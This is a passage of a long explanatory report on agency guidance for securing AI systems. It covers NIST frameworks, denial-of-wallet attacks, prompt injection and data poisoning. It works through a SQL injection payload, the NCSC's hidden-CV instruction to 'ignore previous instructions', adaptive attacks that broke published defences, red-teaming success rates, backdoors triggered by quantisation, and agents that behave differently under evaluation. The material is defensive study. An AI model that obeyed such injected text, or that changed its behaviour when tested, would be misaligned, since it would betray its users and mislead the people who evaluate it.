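SP 800-218A, which NIST published in final form in July 2024, is the layer of guidance closest to a developer's daily work. It builds on the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for software producers such as protecting code from tampering and responding to vulnerabilities. SP 800-218A keeps those practices and adds tasks and notes for generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. In slides dated 17 January 2024, while NIST was still preparing the document, CISA's Jonathan Spring proposed adding the generative AI updates to the form on which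 software suppliers to the US government attest that they follow secure practices (Spring, 2024).

The control overlays (COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) are more detailed but less far along. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for one kind of system and adjusts or supplements them. NIST proposed the AI overlays in August 2025. Captain Compliance's *NIST Unveils Draft Guidelines to Reshape Cybersecurity Strategies*, a compliance blog post about the profile NIST drafted that December, still called them "planned".

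The Cyber AI Profile is the broadest layer. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve but leaves the choice of controls open. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. More than 6,500 people had joined the community that NIST consulted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft has AI considerations for every item in the framework. These considerations cover protecting AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and defenders' use of AI.

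The profile is behind schedule. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) reported that NIST planned a fuller draft for early 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026, including one on extending the technical content. In mid-November its project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, used the new name but still offered only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". So of NIST's three AI layers, only the one for software developers is known to be final.

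Goal 2.L of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, "Secure Sensitive Data", is an example of an old rule applied to AI. Under it, organisations should not store passwords and other sensitive data in readable form, and should let only authorised users reach them. In their deployment guidance, the NSA and its partners apply the goal to model weights, outputs and logs. They advise organisations to encrypt these in storage and to keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated device for protecting keys. They also cite the goal when advising organisations to isolate the weights in a vault or a closed-off part of the network.

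So far, only the list of secrets to protect has changed. But encrypting a stored model doesn't stop attacks through queries, because the model has to be in use to answer them. The agencies therefore also recommend that the interface return only as much information as the task requires, a measure that goal 2.L doesn't need for a list of passwords. The shop's photo checker, for example, could report "damaged" or "not damaged" without a confidence score to several decimal places. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because even the short answers reveal some information.

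### Denial of service becomes denial of tokens

Flooding a website with junk traffic is one of the oldest attacks on availability. The October 2026 token guidance adapts the defence against such floods to services that charge by the token. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance covers two attacks. In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's token allowance or triggers its rate limits, so that legitimate users can't get answers. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker tries to drain the organisation's budget with complex queries or loops that make the model process its own output repeatedly.

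Loops are expensive because many AI agents re-read all their earlier work at each step. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant adds 1,000 tokens per step and then re-reads everything so far. It processes 1,000 tokens at step one, 2,000 at step two, and so on. After *n* steps the total is 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With an invented price of $2 per million tokens, the costs are:

| Steps | Tokens processed | Cost |
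|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $0.002 |
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.11 |
| 100 | 5,050,000 | $10.10 |

A customer's simple question takes one step. If an attacker finds a message that sends the assistant into a loop of 100 steps, that message costs as much as 5,050 simple questions, because each step re-reads the text of the earlier ones. Ten such messages would use up a daily allowance of 50 million tokens and leave real customers without an assistant until the next day. If there were no daily allowance, only a monthly budget of $10,000, about a thousand such messages would use it up. A supplier's discount for re-reading the same text would make the loop cheaper, but it would still cost far more than 100 separate questions.

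A website's usual defence is to limit how many requests each visitor can send, but ten messages would pass almost any such limit. The shop needs the same kind of limit on something else, such as tokens per visitor or steps per task. A cap of 20 steps would limit each malicious message to 210,000 tokens, or 42 cents.

The cost makes a bigger difference than the units. When junk traffic takes down a website, the owner notices quickly. During a denial-of-wallet attack, the assistant may keep answering everyone promptly while the bill grows, so a monitor that only checks whether the service is running won't detect it. The agencies therefore suggest sending token counts to the software that collects an organisation's security logs and raises alerts, and add that an unusual spike may also be a sign of someone extracting data. This problem also predates language models, since cloud services that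 bill by use already had it.

The rest of the advice resembles ordinary planning for outages. The agencies advise organisations to spread work across several suppliers, use smaller or locally run models for simple tasks, and understand a supplier's pricing and limits before signing. Operators of critical infrastructure should also keep manual procedures ready. When tokens are scarce, they should go first to cyber defence and incident response, then to core business functions such as compliance, and last to routine tasks such as drafting emails. The agencies acknowledge that reserving capacity for the highest-priority work costs extra.

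Putting cyber defence first makes sense if security teams depend on metered AI. An opinion article in SecurityWeek warns that a large malware outbreak could trigger thousands of automated investigations at once and use up a quarter's security budget in a weekend. The scenario is hypothetical, but if it is right, an attacker could cause a denial of wallet by setting off enough alarms, without sending the model a prompt.

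### Does the doctrine hold up?

The main argument for the doctrine, made by Lai and Spring, is that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker can change a model's output by crafting a misleading input, but can also do it by breaking into the server through a known software flaw, which attackers already know how to do. The cases described earlier fit this argument. The PyTorch attackers used a counterfeit package, and the malicious models on Hugging Face exploited a file format.

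The common claim that most real breaches of AI systems use ordinary weaknesses is plausible, but these cases don't prove it. Lai and Spring give no breach figures, and a count would need a fair sample of incidents, including those in which nobody noticed that a model had misbehaved. Investigators know how to look for traces of ordinary break-ins, so such break-ins are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

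*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger claim from a closed meeting on software supply chains, held in July 2025 with 12 participants from six US government agencies. Participants said that systems built on language models are still software, that existing vulnerability catalogues can cover them, and that anyone who analyses them as AI is "missing the bulk of the problem". According to Hamer and colleagues, participants had not said this at any of their earlier summits.

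This is useful evidence of how some practitioners think, but the report is anonymous by design, it doesn't record how many of the 12 agreed, and nobody presented data. Other opinions from the same meeting fit the doctrine less well. Participants didn't know what minimum information a bill of materials for AI should contain. They also wanted to keep language models far from weapons systems and other sensitive technology, because the risks are poorly understood. They would have less reason for that caution if they thought of a language model as just another program.

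The priorities argument also works only if breaking into the underlying system is at least as easy as attacking the model, which is true when the system is badly maintained. If the furniture shop has patched its servers, encrypted its data and trained its staff, breaking in takes skill and time, while typing into the chat window still takes neither. The better an organisation follows the ordinary advice, the more attractive the model becomes as a way in. So the argument justifies doing the ordinary work first, but not doing only that.

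Another objection is that existing frameworks rely on predictable behaviour and stable boundaries, which AI systems often lack. The deployment guidance, for example, recommends validating a system before use and keeping a "last known good state" to return to if something goes wrong. Both measures depend on tests being able to show that a version is good. ASD's ACSC and its partners themselves warn that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts, and that some agents change their behaviour while under evaluation. An organisation could therefore roll back to a version that passed every test but already had the flaw.

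Security boundaries are also harder to draw around AI systems. The deployment guidance asks organisations to identify the security boundaries of their IT and work out how the AI system fits within them. Two years later, the agencies observed that information flows continuously between AI and other systems, increasingly blurring defensive boundaries. They reasonably conclude that all the risks should be managed together, since separate teams would each see only part of an attack. But if nobody can say where the AI system ends, controls that depend on a boundary around it, such as firewalls and network segmentation, will protect it less well than they protect a payroll database.

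The agencies concede much of this. They tell organisations to use established frameworks, but in the same guidance they describe the relevant standards as immature, identify gaps in the security tools for agents, and acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for software that acts on its own.

These positions are compatible because the question of a "separate discipline" combines two questions. One is who should be responsible for securing AI, and under which rules. The agencies have the better case on this question. If a company gave AI security to a separate team, that team and the IT department could easily each assume the other had checked for a counterfeit package like the one in the PyTorch attack. Having one accountable person and one list of risks makes this less likely.

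The agencies' own documents suggest that existing skills and controls aren't enough. It takes knowledge of machine learning to choose a model for robustness, notice data drift or judge whether someone is probing the weights through queries. Participants at the 2025 summit also doubted that the data scientists who build many AI systems have had any security training. The deployment guidance asks for a collaborative culture among data science, infrastructure and security teams, which would help with both gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't specify who needs to learn what.

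Extending a security framework to AI, or reusing familiar security terms, can make the remaining problems harder to see. The Cybersecurity Framework is flexible enough that NIST's draft profile has AI considerations for every item in it. But the items are outcomes, and an organisation can adopt an outcome such as detecting hostile activity without having a detector that works on a language model. The deployment guidance recommends validating and sanitising all input to guard against attacks such as prompt injection. Judging by its wording, this advice is carried over from ordinary software, where programmers have reliable ways to follow it. Prompt injection is the hardest case for the doctrine because no equally reliable method is known for language models.

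## Can prompt injection be fixed as SQL injection was?

Security engineers call the attack on the furniture shop's search box SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to most databases. On 8 December 2025, the UK's NCSC warned that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection.

David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals assume the two attacks are alike. He called the comparison "dangerous" because it leads them to expect a complete fix.

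### How developers fixed SQL injection

The code below is an invented illustration. Suppose the shop's program builds its database command by joining pieces of text:

```
command = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = '" + search + "'"
```

A customer who types `oak table` produces a harmless command:

```
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = 'oak table'
```

An attacker types `' UNION SELECT name, address FROM customers --` instead, and the program sends this:

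```
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = '' UNION SELECT name, address FROM customers --'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the product name early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. `UNION` adds a second list to the results, and the two dashes make the database ignore the leftover quotation mark. The search page then displays every customer's name and address.

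A parameterised query sends the command and the customer's text separately:

```
command = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = ?"
database.execute(command, [search])
```

The question mark can only stand for a value. Whatever a visitor types, the database looks for a product with that name, and the attacker's text matches nothing because no product has such a name. The developer doesn't have to predict or recognise malicious input.

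The shop's other defence, the database account that can read only the catalogue, would have stopped the attacker's command even in the flawed version. David C argues that language models have an equivalent of that restricted account but not of the parameterised query.

### Why a prompt has no equivalent boundary

His example is a recruitment system. The developers instruct a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and their software adds the text of each CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV, for instance in white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives something like this:

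```
Score whether this CV meets our requirements.
[the candidate's education, jobs and skills]
[hidden sentence: an instruction to approve the candidate]
```

As in the flawed search box, the software has joined trusted and untrusted text. A database has separate roles for commands and values, and a parameterised query enforces them. A language model only estimates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far, or P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The employer's instruction and the candidate's hidden sentence are both among the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and nothing in the formula separates instructions from data as the question mark does in a parameterised query.

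Developers can put markers around the CV to label it as data and train the model to disregard instructions between the markers. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency. David C describes these methods as attempts to "overlay" a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one.

Nobody can offer a guarantee like that of the parameterised query because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. That doesn't prove that a well-trained model will fail often. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and they mostly keep them apart. The architecture supports David C's statement that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" better than his stronger claim that the risk "can't be mitigated".

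*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post by CAISI, the AI centre at the US agency NIST, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an "age-old" security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. David C agrees about the cause but adds that the best-known remedy for the old problem won't work here, and CAISI doesn't claim otherwise.

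### An "inherently confusable" deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them.

Suppose the shop has a program that emails order confirmations and can read every order. A visitor enters another customer's order number and the visitor's own email address, and the program sends the details. The visitor didn't need access to the order database, because the program already had it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security making the same point about AI agents: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

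A developer can fix the confirmation program by making it check that the order belongs to the person asking. The check works because the request has a fixed form, with an order number in one field and an address in another. A language model accepts requests in any wording, from anyone whose text reaches it, so the developer has no single place to put a check that covers them all. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable".

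He concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce, and that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The NCSC later took a similar position on agents, advising in May 2026 that an agent isn't ready for deployment if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

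### The NCSC's four groups of measures

David C sorts his advice under four headings that follow a European standard. The first is awareness. Developers need to know that this class of vulnerability exists, and not every course on building AI systems covers it. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk need to know that they can't buy a product that removes it.

He treats secure design as the most important practical step. When a model can call tools, designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use those tools directly, and ask what the worst result would be. As in the NCSC's 2022 principles, protection should come mainly from deterministic safeguards outside the model, such as a refund limit in the payment system.

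He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the shop's assistant reads a customer's email, it should be able to do only what that customer could, such as look up their own order. It shouldn't be able to approve a refund, because customers can't approve their own refunds. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* presents this as least privilege applied to language models. That is a fair description, except that least privilege normally gives a program a fixed set of permissions for its task, whereas here the permissions depend on what the program has just read.

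The rule is severe if applied strictly. If the assistant consults a sofa manual to answer the customer's question, it has read text from a manufacturer with no right to see any orders. It should then lose access to the customer's order, at least while the manual's text can influence what it does. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

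The third group of measures makes attacks harder. Developers can mark external content as data, for example with tags, and David C cites work at Microsoft that found some benefit from this. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of suppliers who claim to "stop" prompt injection.

The fourth is monitoring. An organisation should log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

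### Why a filter is not a fix

Many commercial defences are filters that try to detect malicious text before it reaches the model. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In a hypothetical example, a prompt injection filter would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts to keep an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts below 1%. A parameterised query has no such failure rate, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chance of SQL injection.

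Real attempts aren't independent, and one set of measurements gives an idea of how much this matters. The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injection attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose with more attempts:

| Attempts | Illustrative filter that stops 99% | Opus 4.5 if attempts were independent | Opus 4.5 as measured |
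|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The repetition of 63% in the last row is a coincidence. The measured success rate grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, probably because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others, and repeating an attack on a hard one achieves little. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's success rate more than thirteenfold.

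Filters can also block legitimate work. If a filter discards every email it flags as suspicious, the assistant loses any useful information in those emails along with the attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of the filter PromptGuard on an agent built on a small model. PromptGuard blocked most of the attacks. But during one type of attack, the agent completed only about 16% of its users' tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it from working would have been fairly successful.

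### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most published defences looked good in their inventors' tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that these tests were too easy, because they used fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack programs that took no account of the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one.

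In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generates malicious texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best to generate better ones. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, the text-marking technique from Microsoft that David C mentions, had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but it let through more than 95% under the adaptive attack. The failure rate of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters failed 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. It failed 76% of the time against an attack designed without knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time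 against one designed with that knowledge.

These figures show that the defences can be broken, but they don't measure how often criminals will break them. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a supplier needn't reveal. Two of the 12 defences were also designed mainly against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their results weaken the case for the NCSC's third group of measures. Marking text as data takes little effort and may stop casual attempts, but an organisation shouldn't treat it as a reason to give an assistant more access.

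CAISI had found a similar gap nine months earlier when it tested a single model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. CAISI and British government testers developed new attacks using some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's system.

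In a separate test, CAISI tried to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and sending a login code to a stranger. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, an email contained instructions for the agent to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary.

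The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that all 13 models failed at least once. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

The 0.5% figure could be higher or lower than the chance that a real attack will work. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. On the other hand, the count includes failed experiments by beginners, and successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of ways in. Several companies whose models were in the competition, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had employees among the co-authors.

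The competition also revealed a limit to monitoring. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker can therefore refine an attack on one system and use it on another, whose logs will never contain the failed attempts that David C hopes to detect.

The developers' own figures are lower still, but they measure different things:

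- Anthropic reported that an attack program succeeded against its browser agent 8.0% of the time with Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with additional safeguards.
- For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.
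- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't prove immunity. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose at random. Comparing companies is even harder. A table VentureBeat compiled for an earlier generation of models lists injection tests in four settings for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and none for Google.

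The variety of the attacks also matters. In the study that Help Net Security describes, researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger set was weaker. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think the larger set consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger set produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons they ran. A supplier's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks therefore means little without some measure of how varied those attacks were.

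The same team then rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against these agents. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

Attack success rates are falling, in some tests to a small fraction of what they were in early 2025. This fits David C's prediction that developers can make attacks less likely to succeed, and no measurements so far contradict his view that they can't bring the likelihood to zero. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025, the month of his post, that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

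### Containing the problem by design

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are meant to make the model, or a separate filter, recognise an attack. Some researchers instead assume that attacks on the model will succeed, and design the surrounding software so that a successful attack does little harm.

David C recommends CaMeL, an early example that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. Suppose the shop's manager asks an assistant to email today's deliveries to the warehouse. Before seeing any delivery records, one model turns the request into a short program that fetches today's deliveries, has a second model tidy up the text, and sends the result to the warehouse's address. Ordinary software then runs the program. The second model has no tools. If a customer has hidden an instruction in a delivery note, it may corrupt the wording of the email, but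 it can't add a step to the program.

The drawback is that the assistant must know the steps before it reads anything. A request such as "deal with whatever customers asked for in today's emails" doesn't work, because the right steps depend on what is in the emails.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists this approach among six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

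| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if it is in the user's request | Any request the designers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content passed to those tools | The ability to change plan after reading |
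| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, a number | Distort the result for its own document | Tasks that need documents read together |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that passes between them unseen | Tasks that are hard to divide this way |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | Corrupt the content the program handles | Tasks whose steps depend on the content |
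| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the final answer | Details that the query left out |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a furniture retailer's chatbot among its ten worked cases. It recommends an action selector limited to a list of requests that are all safe to carry out, with separate login checks so that nobody can return another customer's order. It considers a filter that rejects off-topic questions weaker, since an attacker can put a question about sofas and a malicious request in the same message.

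Another case is almost the same as the NCSC's recruitment example. The naive design has a single model read all the CVs together, so a hidden sentence in one can promote its author or disparage everyone else. The map-reduce design has a separate model read each CV and return only fixed items, such as years of experience, which the software uses to rank the candidates. A dishonest candidate can no longer damage the others, but can still make the model report twenty years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could achieve much the same by sending a particularly good-looking CV. But the design still doesn't fully solve David C's example, because a candidate can win an interview with a hidden sentence if nobody checks the score against the CV.

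"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes its designs as giving "provable" resistance. For some attacks this is justified, because text the model never sees can't influence it. But the proof covers only the design, and a careless implementation can undo the protection, for instance by letting free text through where there should be a number. The paper's ten cases are reasoned analyses, not experiments, and Nasr and colleagues didn't attack any system of this kind. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich worked on both papers, so the designers are unlikely to have overlooked how adaptive attackers work. Independent tests of finished systems would be better evidence.

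### How far does this contradict the NCSC?

The two positions overlap more than their wording suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the model itself may remain vulnerable, and they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. David C cites their paper and wants safeguards outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues also called for defences in the architecture after one family of attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios.

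The disagreement is about what good design can achieve. David C writes that the best anyone can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an agent built for a defined task can be secure. They have the better case on harmful actions. If the shop's chatbot can only show customers their own orders and point them to the right page, no wording will make it issue a refund, and calling the remaining risk "residual" understates what the design achieves. But David C is right about harmful content, since in most of the designs injected text can still falsify a summary, a score or the body of an email.

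The security expert Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic. In August 2025 he wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This reasonably describes agents that read anything and can do almost anything. It is too sweeping for a system that chooses from a short list of harmless actions, though some people wouldn't call that an agent.

The US government hasn't settled on an approach. A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) listed least privilege and zero trust as existing good practice. It described agent design patterns, and the training of models to rank instructions, as "novel approaches".

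A strict design can make a coding agent much less useful. The safest one that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe never reads documentation written by outsiders. It sees only a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no explanations or examples. Few programmers would accept this. In August 2026 Willison endorsed a less restrictive approach from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which developers run coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of reach. The agent can still read a malicious web page and act on it, but there is less for it to steal or damage.

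## How do agencies want training data and models protected?

Designs such as CaMeL limit what hostile text can do once a system is running, but they assume that the model is the one its developers meant to build. An attacker can make that assumption false before anyone uses the system by tampering with the training data or the finished model file.

### Why data does some of the work of source code

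In an ordinary program, a developer writes the rule that decides whether a table counts as damaged, but a machine learning system derives the rule from labelled examples. Suppose the furniture shop has a simple photo checker that measures the longest mark in each photograph and sets a cut-off halfway between the average length for tables labelled undamaged and the average for those labelled damaged.

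In this invented example, four undamaged tables have marks of 0, 0, 2 and 2 cm, an average of 1 cm. Four damaged ones have scratches of 8, 8, 10 and 10 cm, an average of 9 cm. The cut-off is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 cm. An attacker then adds four photographs of 9 cm scratches, all labelled undamaged. The undamaged average rises to 40 / 8 = 5 cm, and the cut-off rises to (5 + 9) / 2 = 7 cm. A customer with a 6 cm scratch no longer gets a refund, although the program's code has not changed.

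The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, starts from the premise that "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic". It therefore treats data as part of the AI supply chain, to be protected like any other component.

Data is harder to review than source code, though. A programmer can read a suspicious line of code and work out what it does, but a training set may contain billions of items, and often no single item accounts for a particular behaviour. Testing doesn't fully make up for this, because an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a poisoned image classifier classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. A tester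 who used only ordinary stop signs would have missed the backdoor.

### The agencies' three risk areas

The sheet is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies divide the risks into three areas:

- The data supply chain. Data that someone else collected may be wrong or poisoned when it arrives, and an intruder or employee may alter it afterwards.
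- Maliciously modified data. This covers deliberate poisoning, but the agencies also include problems that need no attacker, such as missing descriptions of the data, duplicate records and unrepresentative samples.
- Data drift, the gradual change in real inputs described earlier.

They match these risks to the six stages of an AI system's life in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework:

| Stage | Examples of data security work | Supply chain | Malicious changes | Drift |
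|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Threat modelling, privacy by design | Yes | | |
| Collect and process data | Integrity checks, access controls, anonymisation | Yes | Yes | |
| Build and use the model | Protecting data and the training environment from tampering | Yes | Yes | |
| Verify and validate | Security testing, including simulated attacks | Yes | Yes | |
| Deploy and use | Strict access controls, secure interfaces, monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
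| Operate and monitor | Risk assessments, audits, secure deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stages repeat. If the shop retrains its assistant on customers' ratings, it has to validate the model again.

The agencies suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. Speed is a reasonable first guess but a poor test. Drift can be abrupt, as in one of the agencies' own examples, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also poison data slowly, and a backdoor may cause no measurable change until someone uses the trigger. An abrupt change is a good reason to investigate, but a gradual one isn't evidence that there is no attack.

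### Provenance, hashes and signatures

The sheet lists ten general measures, most of which would suit any sensitive database. They include encryption, certified storage devices, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Organisations should classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly. They should also process data on trusted infrastructure, such as secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that isolate data while programs work on it.

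Provenance records, which log where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, matter more for AI than for most databases. The agencies want these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If the shop finds that one photographer's labels were false, it can look up every photograph from that person and every model trained on those photographs. Without the ledger, it might have to discard the whole collection.

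A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Suppose the shop buys 20,000 labelled photographs, 50 of which a dishonest contractor has already mislabelled. The shop calculates the collection's hash and stores it with a copy of the collection. An intruder then changes one more label. When the shop recalculates the hash, the codes differ, so it restores the stored copy. The hash doesn't reveal the contractor's 50 false labels, because they were already in the collection when the shop first calculated it, and the shop trains its model on them.

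The check worked as designed, but it showed only that Thursday's data was identical to Tuesday's, not that Tuesday's data was clean. It also depends on where the shop keeps the hash, because an intruder who can replace both the hash and the photographs can make the altered data pass.

A digital signature deals with that last problem. The signer uses a secret key to sign the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The intruder can still change the data but can't sign the new version without the secret key. The agencies recommend signing the original dataset and having anyone who later changes it sign the revised version. If a database fails its certificate check before training, they advise stopping the training and auditing it.

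### What a signed model file proves

If the shop downloads a finished photo checker with a valid signature from a company it knows, the signature shows that someone with the company's key signed this exact file. It rules out tampering by the download site and gives the shop someone to hold responsible. That would help somewhat against malicious uploads like those Smith and Ingram report were still appearing on Hugging Face in early 2025.

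A company's signature on a model would still be valid if the company had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. It would also be valid if an attacker had signed the model with a stolen key, or if a dishonest employee had put harmful code in the file before it was signed, using a format that lets code run when the model loads.

The model may also change legitimately after the download. Engineers often quantise a large model, storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The original signature doesn't cover the new file. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers prepared a model so that quantisation triggered the harmful behaviour. The shop could verify the signature, test the full-size model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the attack by quantising it. It should therefore test the version it will run, and sign that version itself.

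Smith and Ingram recommend combining checksums or signatures with other measures, including scanning for backdoors and malicious code, testing in an isolated environment, and using the safe loading options in many AI libraries. They caution that safe loading options can also have gaps. For example, Keras, a library for building models, added a safe mode to stop one kind of hidden code, but the library could still load the old, vulnerable code when a model file came from an older version.

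### How cheap is poisoning?

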